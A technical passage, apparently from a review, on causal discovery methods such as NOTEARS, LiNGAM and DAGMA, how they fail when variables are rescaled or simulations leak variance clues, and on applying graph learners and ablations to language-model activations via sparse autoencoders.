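For larger graphs, Ni explains that a variable without parents varies only through its own noise. Any other variable has the same amount of noise plus whatever its parents contribute, so the variable with the smallest variance must have no parents. Once its contribution is subtracted from the rest, the same comparison finds the next variable in the causal order. Peters and Bühlmann prove the result by contradiction. If two different graphs gave the same distribution, there would be a pair of variables with opposite arrows in the two graphs but the same other parents. With those parents held fixed, one variable in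 the pair would have only its noise variance in one graph and a larger variance in the other, which is impossible if the distributions are the same.

This assumption depends on the units of measurement. If we measure the river in units twice as large, every value of X₂ halves. The noise variances of the true model become 1 and 0.25, while those of the reversed model become 0.5 and 0.5. Anyone who assumed equal variances would now conclude that the river causes the rain. Ni therefore advises researchers to treat rescaling as a modelling choice rather than harmless preparation. The theorem extends to unequal variances if the researcher knows their ratios in advance.

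Another way to tell the two directions apart is to assume that the noise is not Gaussian. Shimizu and colleagues introduced this idea in 2006 with LiNGAM, the linear non-Gaussian acyclic model. Suppose U₁ and U₂ are coin flips, each +1 or −1, with the same variances and covariance as before. In the true direction, the river's noise X₂ − X₁ is a fair coin flip whatever the rainfall. In the reverse direction, the leftover is 0.5U₁ − 0.5U₂. When X₂ is 2 or −2, the coins agree and the leftover is 0. When X₂ is 0, the coins differ and the leftover is 1 or −1. The leftover is therefore uncorrelated with X₂ but not independent of it, so the reversed model violates the requirement that noise be independent of the cause.

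The general result rests on the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. If two weighted sums of independent variables are independent of each other, then every variable that appears in both sums is Gaussian. The river level and the reversed model's leftover both contain U₁ and U₂, so they can be independent only if both noise terms are Gaussian. LiNGAM needs information that covariances don't contain, and nearly Gaussian noise supplies little of it.

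Data can determine the causal direction even when the noise is Gaussian, if the mechanism is curved. In an additive noise model, the effect is a function of its causes plus independent noise. In the model X₂ = X₁² + U₂, for example, X₂ scatters around the curve in the same way at every value of X₁. In the reverse direction, X₁ is near either 3 or −3 when X₂ is near 9, but clusters around 0 when X₂ is near 0. A function of X₂ plus independent noise can't produce this pattern, because independent noise has the same distribution at every value of X₂.

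Peters and colleagues extend the two-variable result to any number of variables, proving that additive noise models are identifiable under mild conditions. The best-known exception is the linear Gaussian case. *On the Intersection Property of Conditional Independence* (2014) relaxes one of the conditions by allowing noise that cannot take every value, provided its range has no gaps. Ni warns that a regression from effect to cause may predict accurately and still leave errors that depend on its input, so a network's predictive accuracy does not show which variable is the cause.

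Zhang and Hyvärinen (2012), in *On the Identifiability of the Post-Nonlinear Causal Model*, allow a further invertible distortion g, such as a sensor's uneven response, so that X₂ = g(f(X₁) + U₂). They show that if such a model held in both directions, the function and the densities would have to satisfy a differential equation. For smooth densities and noise that can take any value, this equation has only five families of solutions. One is the linear Gaussian case, and the other four require noise with particular exponential forms. If f is not invertible, as with the square above, the direction is always identifiable.

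An example from one of these exceptional families shows how much depends on the assumptions. Let A and B be independent exponential variables, with X₁ = −log A and X₂ = X₁ + log B. The equation is linear and the noise is non-Gaussian, so the arrow is identifiable under LiNGAM's assumptions. But it is also true that

X₁ = log(1 + exp(X₂)) − log(A + B)

and A + B is independent of X₂, which depends only on the ratio B/A. The reversed model is therefore a valid additive noise model with a curved mechanism. Someone who insists on straight lines can identify the arrow from these data, while someone who allows curves cannot.

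### What interventional data add

Experiments can distinguish equivalent graphs, as they did for the lawn, without assuming anything about the shape of the equations. Which graphs they distinguish depends on which variable is randomised. The chain A → B → C has two equivalents, the reversed chain and the fork. Randomising B identifies the graph, because only C responds in the chain, only A responds in the reversed chain, and both respond in the fork. Randomising A identifies the graph only if it is the chain, where B and C respond. Neither responds in the fork or the reversed chain, so the experiment can't distinguish those two. Graphs that a given set of experiments can't distinguish form an interventional equivalence class, which is all or part of the original class.

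*Differentiable Causal Discovery from Interventional Data* proves that DCDI's score, a likelihood with a small penalty for each arrow, is highest only for graphs in the true graph's interventional class. The theorem assumes causal sufficiency, unlimited data that include some observations without interventions, and neural networks flexible enough to represent the true distributions. It also assumes an interventional form of faithfulness, which requires each intervention to affect every variable that it could affect. Any graph outside the class scores lower than the true graph, either because it has more arrows and so a larger penalty, or because it can't represent all the distributions at once. The theorem also covers interventions that change the target's mechanism without cutting the arrows into it.

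If the data also include a separate intervention on each variable, the class contains only the true graph, so the best-scoring graph is correct. A second theorem covers experiments whose targets are unknown, such as a drug that acts on unidentified genes. Gu, Song and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result in *Amortized Bayesian Causal Discovery of Extended Factor Graphs* for the most probable graph under their Bayesian method, which they ran on up to 1,000 variables.

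### The causal hierarchy theorem and training text

Without restrictions on the equations, observational data cannot determine the causal direction between two dependent variables. For categorical variables, Ni describes a model that draws X from its observed frequencies, then uses an independent random number to pick Y with the observed probabilities for that X. Swapping the roles of X and Y gives a model with the opposite arrow and the same joint frequencies.

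Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2022) proved a much more general result, the causal hierarchy theorem, in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. It concerns Pearl's three levels of association, intervention and counterfactual. For almost every SCM, the observational distribution is not enough to answer some questions about interventions, and even the results of every possible experiment are not enough to answer some counterfactual questions. "Almost every" means that exceptions exist, but a randomly drawn SCM has zero probability of being one. The theorem is consistent with LiNGAM and the other results above because it compares the true SCM with all other SCMs, whereas those results exclude most alternatives by assumption.

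The theorem makes precise Pearl's argument that a network trained only to predict stays at the level of association. If its training data are purely observational, a larger network or more data of the same kind will not determine what interventions would do. Determining that also requires causal assumptions from outside the data.

This argument limits what the data can justify, but a network might still contain the right graph. For example, training might favour simple mechanisms and so happen to settle on that graph. The preference for simplicity would then serve as an assumption like those above, and someone would have to show that it holds, which low prediction error would not do.

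The usual reply is that training text can itself describe interventions. For example, a gardener's diary might record on most days whether the gardener found the sprinkler on or off. On other days, chosen at random, it records that the gardener switched the sprinkler off, whatever the weather. A perfect next-word predictor would give the ground a 0.42 chance of being wet after "I found the sprinkler off" and a 0.27 chance after "I switched the sprinkler off". It would have learned the result of an intervention purely from associations between words. The theorem still applies to the process that generated the diary, but the diary contains experimental results about the lawn.

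The reply refutes the claim that prediction alone can never teach a network about interventions. It doesn't show that the network has a causal graph, since a network that had only memorised two frequencies would give the same answers. Real text also differs from the diary because people usually intervene for a reason. A gardener who switches the sprinkler off only when rain is coming leaves a record that misleads in the same way as passive observation. Butkus and Kriegeskorte have tested Pearl's claim directly by training a transformer on strings that describe interventions.

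### From an identifiable graph to the optimiser's answer

Finding an identifiable graph requires a score whose best value belongs to the true graph and an optimiser that reaches that value. Identifiability, the correctness of the score and the success of the optimiser each need a separate proof, and Ni warns in particular that better computation need not strengthen identification.

Lachapelle and colleagues connect identifiability to GraN-DAG's likelihood score. With unlimited data, this score is highest only when the model reproduces the true distribution. If the model can represent exactly the SCMs that meet a set of identifying assumptions, and the true SCM is one of them, then only one graph can reproduce that distribution, so the best-scoring graph is the true one.

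A method can still fail to recover an identifiable graph if its score is poorly matched to the data. In the river example with coin-flip noise, measured in the larger units, the arrow is identifiable because the noise is non-Gaussian. But the least-squares loss is 0.625 for the true graph and 0.5 for the reversed one, so the basic version of NOTEARS would favor the wrong arrow however much data it had.

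In their 2024 work on Markov equivalence, Deng and colleagues looked for a score that behaves sensibly even when the graph is not identifiable. A Gaussian distribution over d variables can have up to d! tied models, or about 3.6 million for ten variables. They start from the likelihood and use a penalty to select the models with the fewest arrows. The L1 penalty is unsuitable because it charges for the size of the weights. In the Gaussian river example, where the likelihoods tie, a small L1 penalty favours the reversed arrow because its weight is 0.5 and not 1. Deng and colleagues use a quasi-MCP penalty instead, a variant of the minimax concave penalty. For a weight t it charges

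λ(|t| − t²/2δ) if |t| < δ, and λδ/2 otherwise

Every arrow stronger than δ therefore costs the same, and the penalty in effect counts arrows while remaining usable with gradient descent.

They prove that, for small enough λ and δ, the best-scoring models are exactly the sparsest ones that fit, with probability approaching one as the data grow. Under faithfulness, these make up the Markov equivalence class of the true graph. In the Gaussian case, standardising the data leaves the best-scoring graphs unchanged, so the choice of units no longer matters. The tie between rainfall and river remains, as it should, because both models have one arrow. Without faithfulness, the sparsest graph may be wrong. For the dam whose releases cancel the rain, the true graph has three arrows, but the false graph that PC returned fits equally well with two.

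These results describe what happens as the data grow without limit. Deng, Lee and Aragam (2026), in *Nonasymptotic causal structure learning in generalized linear DAGs with continuous optimization*, prove guarantees for a finite number of rows. They use the same penalty and assume that each variable follows a generalised linear model given its parents, such as a logistic model for yes-or-no variables or a Poisson model for counts. With n rows and d variables, every best-scoring solution puts the variables in an order that fits one of the sparsest graphs, with probability at least 1 − 2/(dn). The squared error in the weights, averaged over the variables, shrinks roughly in proportion to d/n.

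The conditions are demanding. The number of rows must grow at least as fast as the fourth power of the number of variables, apart from logarithmic factors, so doubling the variables requires about 16 times as much data. The weakest arrow must be stronger than a threshold that falls only as the data grow. Causal orders that can't reproduce the distribution must also fit clearly worse than those that can.

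Both sets of theorems are about global optima, and neither guarantees that gradient descent finds one. For a fork of three variables, Deng and colleagues started their optimiser from 100,000 random points, and it typically came very close to a global optimum. With 50 variables, standardising the data made the graphs it found somewhat less accurate. Standardisation can't change which graphs score best, so Deng and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to the difficulty of optimising over larger graphs.

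Deng, Lee and Aragam compared their method's results with random graphs that had the same number of arrows. For logistic models with ten variables and about ten arrows, the average structural Hamming distance between equivalence classes was 2.3, against 16.9 for the random graphs. With about 40 arrows, the average distance was 16.7, against 33.5. The method did far better than chance, but on the denser graphs its results were still far from the answer the theorems describe for the global optimum.

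## How differentiable graph learners fail in simulations and on real data

NOTEARS finds the right arrow between rainfall and river level only when the data are in certain units. Recording rainfall in millimetres instead of centimetres, an arbitrary choice, can reverse the arrow.

### How a change of units reverses an arrow

For two variables, the least-squares score of a graph is the variance of the supposed cause plus the variance left in the supposed effect after regressing it on the supposed cause. The table gives this score for the river example with unlimited data. Standardising a variable means subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, which makes its variance 1.

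| Measurement | Rainfall to river (true) | River to rainfall | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 | True arrow |
| Both variables standardised | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | Tie |
| Rainfall in units ten times finer | 100 + 1 = 101 | 2 + 50 = 52 | Reversed arrow |

The weather and the river are the same in every row. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, give the general rule. If two variables A and B have correlation ρ, the score for A → B minus the score for B → A is

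ρ²(Var(A) − Var(B))

so the lower score always belongs to the arrow from the variable with the smaller variance to the one with the larger. With two variables, least squares only compares variances, and more data will not change the answer.

Measuring every variable in the same units doesn't solve the problem. Reisach and colleagues give the example of a darts player, whose distance from the board affects how far the dart lands from its target. Both are measured in centimetres, but the cause may well vary more than the effect.

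Kaiser and Sipos (2021), in *Unsuitability of NOTEARS for Causal Graph Discovery*, found the same problem with four variables, linear equations and uniform noise. NOTEARS came close to the true weights on the original data but reversed an arrow on standardised data. A version of LiNGAM found the true graph both times, so the data contained enough information to determine the direction, but the least-squares score didn't use it. They also multiplied one variable by increasing factors, up to 32, and the arrows that had pointed away from it came to point at it. A variable with a large variance contributes most to the score, so the graph that minimises the score is one that explains as much of that variance as possible. According to Kaiser and Sipos, anyone who can rescale all the variables can produce any causal order they like.

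They conclude that NOTEARS and methods with similar scores are unsuitable for finding true causal relationships in real data. That seems fair for any table that mixes different kinds of quantity, since nothing then fixes their relative scales. The conclusion would not apply if there were independent reasons to think the noise variances equal, though such reasons must be rare.

A variable's scale can also differ between populations. In *Differentiable and Transportable Structure Learning*, Berrevoets, Seedat and colleagues (2023) imagine two hospitals whose patients differ in age but share the same biology. They argue that NOTEARS can return a different graph for each hospital, although one graph is true of both. The least-squares score alone can cause this. Suppose that in two valleys each unit of rain raises the river by half a unit, with a noise variance of 1, but the variance of rainfall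 is 1 in the first valley and 2 in the second. Lower scores are better. In the first valley, the true arrow scores 2 and the reversed arrow 2.05, so the true arrow is preferred. In the second, the true arrow scores 3 and the reversed arrow 2.83, so the reversed arrow is preferred. Berrevoets and colleagues propose training a separate learner on each dataset and penalising differences between the resulting graphs. This pushes the learners towards the same graph, but that graph could still be wrong.

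### Why simulated data hid the problem

The studies that introduced these methods reported excellent results because they mostly used simulated data. In a typical simulation, the researcher draws a random DAG, gives each arrow a random weight between 0.5 and 2 in absolute value, and generates the data from the equations. Each variable combines its own noise with variation from its ancestors, so variances tend to grow along the arrows. Two thirds of the weights exceed 1 in absolute value and so amplify the variance passed along their arrows.

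Reisach and colleagues measure this tendency with varsortability, the share of directed paths that lead from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one, with ties counted as half. When varsortability is 1, sorting the variables by variance gives a correct causal order. For standardised data it is 0.5, and sorting is no better than guessing. Varsortability averaged more than 0.94 in their linear simulations and more than 0.71 in their nonlinear ones.

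Sortnregress is a deliberately naive algorithm that tests how well variance alone can recover a graph. It sorts the variables by variance and then regresses each one on those before it, with a penalty that removes weak arrows. On graphs with 50 variables and 100 arrows, it matched NOTEARS and GOLEM. After the variables were standardised, sortnregress was no better than a random ordering, and both NOTEARS and the version of GOLEM that assumes equal noise variances became far worse. They also failed to recover the Markov equivalence class, so their errors weren't limited to arrow directions that observational data can't determine. A greedy search that used the same score but added one arrow at a time also got worse, so gradient descent wasn't the only cause.

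The same kind of clue had already decided the 2019 Causality 4 Climate competition. Ordinary regressions on the raw data beat causal discovery algorithms because the size of a regression coefficient indicated whether a causal link existed.

### A clue that survives standardisation

Many researchers responded by standardising their simulated data, but this removes only one of the clues. In a chain from rain to river level to flooded fields, with every weight and noise variance equal to 1, the variances are 1, 2 and 3. The correlation is 0.71 between rain and river and 0.82 between river and fields, because the noise added at each step is a smaller share of the total. Standardising doesn't change these correlations, so one can still guess that the arrows run from the weaker correlation towards the stronger.

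Reisach and colleagues tested this rule on standardised data from random chains. With weights between 0.5 and 2 in absolute value, it found the right direction 73% of the time for three variables and 97% for ten. A chain and its reversal are Markov equivalent, so with Gaussian noise no amount of data from a single chain can identify its direction. The rule works because the simulator draws weights and noise levels from ranges that are the same at every position in the chain. With weights between 0.1 and 0.9, its accuracy for ten variables fell to 56%.

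Reisach, Tami and colleagues (2023), in *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order*, used this clue to define a second measure, R²-sortability, which replaces the variance in varsortability with R². A variable's R² is the fraction of its variance that a regression on all the other variables explains, and it doesn't depend on units.

They also explain when the pattern should appear. In a long chain with independently drawn weights w, the variance grows without limit if the average of log|w| is positive. The noise added at each step stays bounded, so its share of the variance shrinks towards zero and R² approaches 1. For weights spread evenly between 0.5 and 2, the average of log|w| is about 0.16, so the usual simulations meet the condition. After standardisation, the variables far down such a chain are almost exact functions of their parents, so they contain much less noise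 than people usually intend when they simulate noisy data.

An algorithm that sorts variables by R² did well on standardised data with 20 variables and 40 arrows. On graphs with a few highly connected variables, it beat PC and a fast version of greedy equivalence search at all but the lowest levels of R²-sortability. A good score on standardised simulated data may therefore still reflect a pattern created by the simulator. Nobody knows how common high R²-sortability is outside simulations.

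### Does variance explain the results?

Ng, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *Structure Learning with Continuous Optimization*, dispute that varsortability explains when these methods succeed. They give an example in which varsortability equals 1 but least squares fails. A affects B with weight 0.5, A affects C with weight 1, and B affects C with weight 0.5. The noise variances are 0.5 for A, 1 for B and 0.5 for C. The variables then have variances of 0.5, 1.13 and 1.53, so sorting by variance gives the right order. But reversing the arrow between B and C lowers the least-squares score from 2 to 1.92. In 100 simulations with a million rows each, NOTEARS, equal-variance GOLEM and an exhaustive search all returned the reversed arrow.

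Their own explanation starts from a theorem by Loh and Bühlmann. With unlimited data, least squares finds the true graph if the noise ratio (the largest noise variance divided by the smallest) is below 1 + ξ/d, where d is the number of variables and ξ is the gap in score between the true graph and the next best. Equal noise variances give a ratio of 1, which always meets this condition. Standardising divides each noise variance by the total variance of its variable, which can make the ratio very large. In the river example it only rises from 1 to 2, but in simulated graphs with 50 variables and a few arrows per variable it averaged about 2,079. On this account, standardising breaks the assumption that justified the score, so any method that uses least squares should do worse. When Ng and colleagues raised the noise ratio without standardising the data, NOTEARS, equal-variance GOLEM, a greedy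 search and an exact search all got worse.

The other version of GOLEM, which lets the noise variances differ, fails for a different reason. Its likelihood score ranks graphs the same way whatever the units. Even so, on unstandardised data with 50 variables, 50 arrows, a million rows and a varsortability of 0.97, its graphs were on average 120 corrections away from the true equivalence class. PC's were 1.6 away, and a graph with no arrows would have been 50 away. When Ng and colleagues started GOLEM from the graph that a greedy equivalence search had found, it did well, with or without standardisation. This suggests that the optimiser gets stuck in poor local solutions when it starts from an empty graph. They also used the same score in NOTEARS, DAGMA and two other differentiable methods, and none got below 70 corrections with a million rows. Switching to a newer acyclicity function didn't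 help.

With the scale-invariant likelihood score of Deng and colleagues, the best-scoring graphs no longer depend on the variables' units, but the optimiser still has to find one of them.

Ng and colleagues found another way in which the usual simulations make these methods look better than they are. In simulations with a million rows and true weights a quarter or half as large as usual, the standard threshold of 0.3 made every method worse because it deleted true arrows. They point out that earlier comparisons with older algorithms may have been unfair, since the threshold relies on knowledge of how strong the true arrows are.

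The explanations based on varsortability and equal noise variances overlap more than they first appear to. Simulated data with equal noise variances usually have high varsortability as well, and standardising destroys both. Ng and colleagues' counterexample shows that high varsortability isn't enough for success, but neither explanation gives any reason to expect results on raw simulated data to carry over to real data in arbitrary units.

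### Twelve algorithms and eight broken assumptions

Scale is only one of the assumptions that real data may violate. The 2025 benchmark by Yi and colleagues is a broad test of the others, with more than 70,000 runs of its 12 algorithms on over 2,400 simulated datasets. Yi and colleagues broke eight assumptions:

- hidden common causes
- errors of measurement
- rows that depend on earlier rows
- noise levels that differ between two parts of the data
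- effects that cancel, which violates faithfulness
- standardised data
- missing values
- curved equations for methods that assume straight lines, and the reverse

They conclude that differentiable methods are robust to all of these except the change of scale. The table gives average structural Hamming distances for linear equations, ten variables and 2,000 rows. The true graphs have 20 arrows, so an empty graph would score 20.

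| Method | No violation | Hidden causes | Measurement error | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOTEARS | 1.5 | 8.5 | 12.5 | 18.0 |
| GOLEM | 1.4 | 6.7 | 17.8 | 17.5 |
| DAGMA | 1.2 | 8.4 | 12.6 | 17.9 |
| PC | 12.4 | 18.1 | 19.4 | 12.4 |
| Greedy equivalence search | 13.8 | 25.9 | 20.2 | 13.8 |
| Sorting by variance | 11.2 | 17.6 | 19.6 | 30.7 |
| Random graph | 25.6 | 27.9 | 25.9 | 26.7 |

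Yi and colleagues call a method robust if it still performs well when an assumption fails, and in practice they judge this largely by comparison with the other algorithms. NOTEARS makes about eight times as many mistakes with measurement error as without it, but it counts as robust because most of the other algorithms do worse. An overseer would care more about the absolute number of mistakes. The graph NOTEARS produces needs 12.5 corrections when the true graph has 20 arrows, which is closer to the 20 corrections an empty graph would need than to zero.

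Some of the robustness is easy to explain. Least squares doesn't rely on faithfulness, so NOTEARS averaged only 2.7 errors when effects cancelled. For missing values, Yi and colleagues deleted incomplete rows at random and kept the total number of rows the same, so the problem barely changed. Measurement error does more damage because its size in these simulations was proportional to each variable's variance, so it added more noise to variables further along the causal order and made the noise variances unequal.

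Structural intervention distance is a more relevant measure for anyone who wants to use a graph to answer causal questions. It counts the ordered pairs of variables for which the graph implies the wrong intervention effect, out of 90 pairs for ten variables. NOTEARS averaged 1.8 such errors with no violation, 9.5 with hidden causes and 19.6 with measurement error. On standardised data it averaged 60.5, hardly better than the 64.0 for random graphs.

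Calling a method "robust" is even less informative when the equations are nonlinear, because the errors are high from the start. On one set of nonlinear equations, NOTEARS-MLP needed 12.4 corrections with every assumption satisfied and 17.0 with hidden causes. The relative increase was much smaller than in the linear case only because there was less accuracy to lose. CAM, an older method that first searches for an order of the variables and then selects arrows, needed 4.7 corrections on the same data, whether standardised or not. Yi and colleagues object that these equations happen to suit CAM. On equations generated by small random neural networks, NOTEARS-MLP needed 8.1 corrections and CAM needed 12.4, but standardising the data raised NOTEARS-MLP to 18.2 and left CAM at 12.4.

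Real data probably violate several assumptions at once. When the linear simulations combined hidden causes, measurement error, uneven noise and dependent rows, DAGMA's graphs needed 17.9 corrections, NOTEARS's 18.6 and GOLEM's 19.7. DAGMA did best of all the algorithms tested, and a graph with no arrows would have needed about two more corrections than DAGMA's.

Even these figures somewhat overstate how well the algorithms would perform in practice, because Yi and colleagues gave each algorithm the settings that worked best on each dataset. Choosing settings that way requires knowing the true graph.

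### The Sachs protein data

Few real systems have a causal graph that is known with much confidence. The usual test is a dataset that Sachs and colleagues published in 2005, with measurements of 11 proteins and phospholipids in individual human cells. Biologists broadly accept a graph of 17 arrows for these molecules. Yi and colleagues ran their algorithms on 7,466 cells. The score for a graph with no arrows comes from the 2023 paper by Reisach and colleagues.

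| Method | Structural Hamming distance | Structural intervention distance |
|---|---|---|
| DAGMA | 12 | 42 |
| NOTEARS-MLP | 14 | 46 |
| GraN-DAG | 15 | 45 |
| GOLEM | 15 | 58 |
| NOTEARS | 17 | 48 |
| No arrows | 17 | 53 |
| PC | 22 | 49 |
| Random graph | 33 | 56 |

DAGMA ranked first among the algorithms, as Yi and colleagues stress, but its graph needed only five fewer corrections than an empty one and was still wrong about 42 of the 110 possible interventions. NOTEARS's graph needed as many corrections as the empty one. GOLEM's needed slightly fewer, but it was wrong about more interventions than the empty graph was.

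The ranking also depends on which cells are included. The 2023 study used only the 853 observational cells and resampled them 30 times. PC was then the best of the five algorithms compared, with an average structural Hamming distance of 11.4, compared with 22 on the larger dataset, but none of the five did particularly well. In their earlier study of the same cells, Reisach and colleagues found that most algorithms, including NOTEARS and GOLEM, did about as well as a random ordering or an empty graph. Varsortability was only 0.57, and standardising had a small and inconsistent effect, as one would expect if variance carried little information about the causal order.

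Sachs is a single small network, so a difference of two or three arrows between algorithms could easily be luck. Researchers have also built tests from gene-perturbation experiments on single cells and from laboratory rigs with known wiring. Their advantage is that researchers can intervene and compare the outcome with the graph's prediction.

### Why the output always looks like a causal graph

A differentiable DAG learner returns a DAG for any table of numbers, even for the standardised river data, where the two directions tie. Kaiser and Sipos analyse an extreme case in which one variable is an exact multiple of the other. A table of the same distances in metres and in feet would be an example. Neither column causes the other, but the least-squares score favours an arrow from metres to feet because the feet column has the larger variance.

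The lack of cycles therefore comes from the method, as does much of the sparsity, which the penalty and threshold produce. The algorithm would produce an acyclic graph with a few strong arrows whether or not it had found any causes. The same would be true for a network's activations, whose scales are as arbitrary as the choice between metres and feet.

Simulations are still useful for finding faults. If a method fails with a million rows and every assumption satisfied, as the unequal-variance version of GOLEM did, there is little reason to trust it on harder data. Simulations can also show which broken assumption does the most damage. But when a method succeeds, the result holds only for data like the simulator's, and researchers usually can't tell whether their real data is similar. Intervening is a more direct check. If the dam's operators release water, the river rises and the rainfall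 doesn't change, which rules out an arrow from river to rainfall in any units.

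## Running graph learners on a network's own activations

A graph learner needs only a table of numbers, so researchers can apply one to a trained network. They run the network on a few hundred prompts and record its activations, with a row for each prompt and a column for each quantity they want in the graph. NOTEARS or a similar method then returns a DAG. If that DAG were correct, an overseer would have a causal model taken from the network's internals and would not have to trust the network's answers.

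### Sparse autoencoders supply the variables

Single activations make poor variables, because each one tends to respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore use features from a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few simpler parts. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) gives the usual form:

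x = b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + ε

Here x is the list of activations at some point in the network, b is a constant, and ε is the error. Each v is a fixed direction of length 1 that represents one feature, and the matching f is the strength of that feature on the current input. Training keeps the error small while holding most of the f values at zero. Many of the resulting features respond to something a person can name, such as dates or words ending in "-self".

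### Causal Concept Graphs

Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, carried out the proposal almost literally. They used GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 language model with 24 layers and 355 million weights, and 300 examples from each of three sets of reasoning questions. For each prompt, they averaged the residual stream at layer 12 over all tokens. Their autoencoder had 256 features, of which exactly 13 were active on any prompt. They kept the 64 most often active features and fitted a weighted graph to them by least squares, with an L1 penalty and an acyclicity penalty. The three graphs had between 226 and 260 arrows.

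Meherab and colleagues attribute their acyclicity penalty to DAGMA, but its formula is the matrix exponential one from NOTEARS. They added the penalty to the loss with a small fixed coefficient, and it ended at about 5 × 10⁻⁴ for each graph, which they treat as zero. Two opposite arrows between the same pair of features, each with a weight of 0.15, would give the same value. The method counts any weight above 0.01 as an arrow, so the reported values don't show that the graphs are acyclic.

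### What the Causal Fidelity Score measures

To check the arrows, Meherab and colleagues devised the Causal Fidelity Score. They take the 20 features with the most outgoing arrows, pair each with a random feature, and set each feature to zero to measure how much its children change. The score is the average ratio of the top feature's effect to the random feature's effect, so 1 means no better than chance. Their graphs averaged 5.65, compared with 1.03 for a random choice of features. They take this as direct evidence that the graph identifies features with a large causal reach.

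But they set the features to zero inside the fitted linear model and never rerun GPT-2. In that model, removing feature i lowers the prediction for child j by the activation of i times the weight of the arrow. Added up over the prompts and averaged over the children, the effect is

Δᵢ = (total activation of i) × (average weight of its outgoing arrows)

Every term comes from the activation table or the fitted weights, so a wrong graph can do equally well. If a learner had wrongly returned an arrow from river level to rainfall, setting river level to zero in the fitted model would still change the predicted rainfall.

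The averaging inflates the score further. Meherab and colleagues acknowledge that random features often have no outgoing arrows, which makes their effect zero. The formula replaces that zero with 0.001 to avoid dividing by zero, and caps the ratio at 10. If half of the random features had no outgoing arrows and the other half had the same effect as the features they were paired with, the score would be (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5, close to the reported average. They describe their figure as a lower bound because of the cap, but a ratio that reaches the cap because the comparison feature has no outgoing arrows is little evidence of causal influence.

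Two details also cast doubt on the results. First, the random baseline is 1.032, with a standard deviation of 0.034, on all three datasets, even though the score depends on the graph and the graphs differ. Second, the highest score, 5.77, is on LogiQA, a set of logic puzzles, and Meherab and colleagues attribute it to the dataset's cleaner deductive structure. But their own histogram of prompt lengths shows that the LogiQA prompts contained almost no words, because the dataset stores the context in separate fields. GPT-2 could therefore hardly have produced that score by reasoning through the puzzles.

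### Why activations break the learners' assumptions

A better score would not make the graphs valid, because the data violate the learners' assumptions by construction. All 64 features are functions of the same averaged activations from layer 12, and none is an input to another, so overwriting one feature's value leaves the others unchanged. The computational graph therefore has no arrows among these features, but the learner returned at least 226.

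One could defend the arrows as summarizing how an early version of one concept influences a later version of another. Testing this would require features from several layers, but Meherab and colleagues used only one, which they list as a limitation.

The features share causes: the prompt and all the earlier layers. A prompt about a hospital might activate one feature for medicine and another for buildings, so the two would be correlated even if neither affected the other. Causal sufficiency, the assumption that the features have no unmeasured common causes, is therefore unrealistic here.

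The autoencoder itself creates dependencies between features. Exactly 13 of the 256 features are active on every prompt, so one can switch on only if another switches off. This effect is small on average. If all features were active equally often, the average correlation between the on-off states of two features would be −1/255. But two features that alternate in the thirteenth place could be almost perfectly opposed without any causal link between them. The autoencoder's loss also penalises covariance between features, so the first stage of the method suppresses the associations that the second stage uses to draw arrows.

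Most of the identifiability theorems for observational data also require each variable to have its own independent noise. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* that a network's activations have no such noise, since the same prompt always produces the same activations. A feature's residual in a linear regression is the error from fitting straight lines to curved functions, and it need not be independent of the parents or have equal variance across features. The scale of a feature is also arbitrary, so a least-squares score has no sound basis for choosing an edge's direction.

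It is also unsettled which variables the graph should contain. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that a trained sparse autoencoder shows only that some sparse set of directions reconstructs the activations well, not that the set is unique. Another set could give a graph with different nodes. Readable labels don't establish which set is right, because automatically written descriptions of features can score highly even on random structure.

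### Measuring the edges of the computational graph

Researchers can intervene on a network, so they don't have to infer its computational graph from correlations. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) observes that intervening on a neuron in a simple layered network reveals a causal link to every neuron downstream, which merely reproduces the architecture. A more useful question is which links between interpretable features are strong on a given task. If the features come from different layers, every arrow runs from an earlier layer to a later one, so the graph is acyclic and the learner doesn't need a penalty to enforce this.

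*Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small's Residual Stream* measures these links directly. It places a sparse autoencoder at every layer of GPT-2 small, sets one feature at a time to zero while the model runs, and records the change in the next layer's features. For the text "Copyright (C", the strongest effects formed four chains, which seemed to concern brackets, acronyms and, in two cases, words beginning with C.

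The author then tested each chain on a new text where it should matter, comparing the result of removing the chain with the result of removing an arbitrary feature from each of the same layers.

| Chain | Expected continuation | Original probability | Drop without the chain | Drop in the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | ")" | 42.2% | 42.2 points | 3.0 points |
| Acronyms | "DI" | 99.9% | 80.7 points | 1.5 points |
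| C-words (first chain) | "NET" | 14.9% | 14.9 points | 14.8 points |

The first two chains pass the test well. The third fails because removing arbitrary features did the same damage as removing the chain's own. Two broader checks also disappointed the author. Keeping only a chain's features wrecked the output, and removing a chain in unrelated web text had apparently random effects when it should have had none. Still, a chain can fail this test, as the third did, which the Causal Fidelity Score does not allow.

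Ablation can make an important component look unimportant, because later layers can compensate for a disabled one. McGrath and colleagues compared each layer's direct contribution to the score of the most likely next token with the drop in that score when they disabled the layer. In most layers the two measures correlated poorly, and the drop was usually smaller than the direct contribution. Joshi and colleagues add that a successful ablation shows the effect of that particular change on the prompts tested, but doesn't show that the behaviour has a unique location in the network.

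Testing every possible link separately is slow, so some methods use gradients. Edge pruning, which Bhaskar and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives each link in the computational graph an adjustable gate and uses gradient descent to learn which gates to keep open. Like NOTEARS, it turns a search over graphs into a continuous optimisation, but it runs the network itself at each step and checks whether the remaining links preserve the network's behaviour. According to Yin and colleagues, it has scaled to a model with 13 billion weights. But it needs a gate for every candidate link, and there are about a billion possible links between two layers with 32,768 features each.

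Attribution graphs, which researchers at Anthropic published in 2025, estimate how much each active feature contributes, on a single prompt, to later features and to the output. Researchers can test a graph by suppressing a feature in the original model and checking whether later features respond as the graph predicts.

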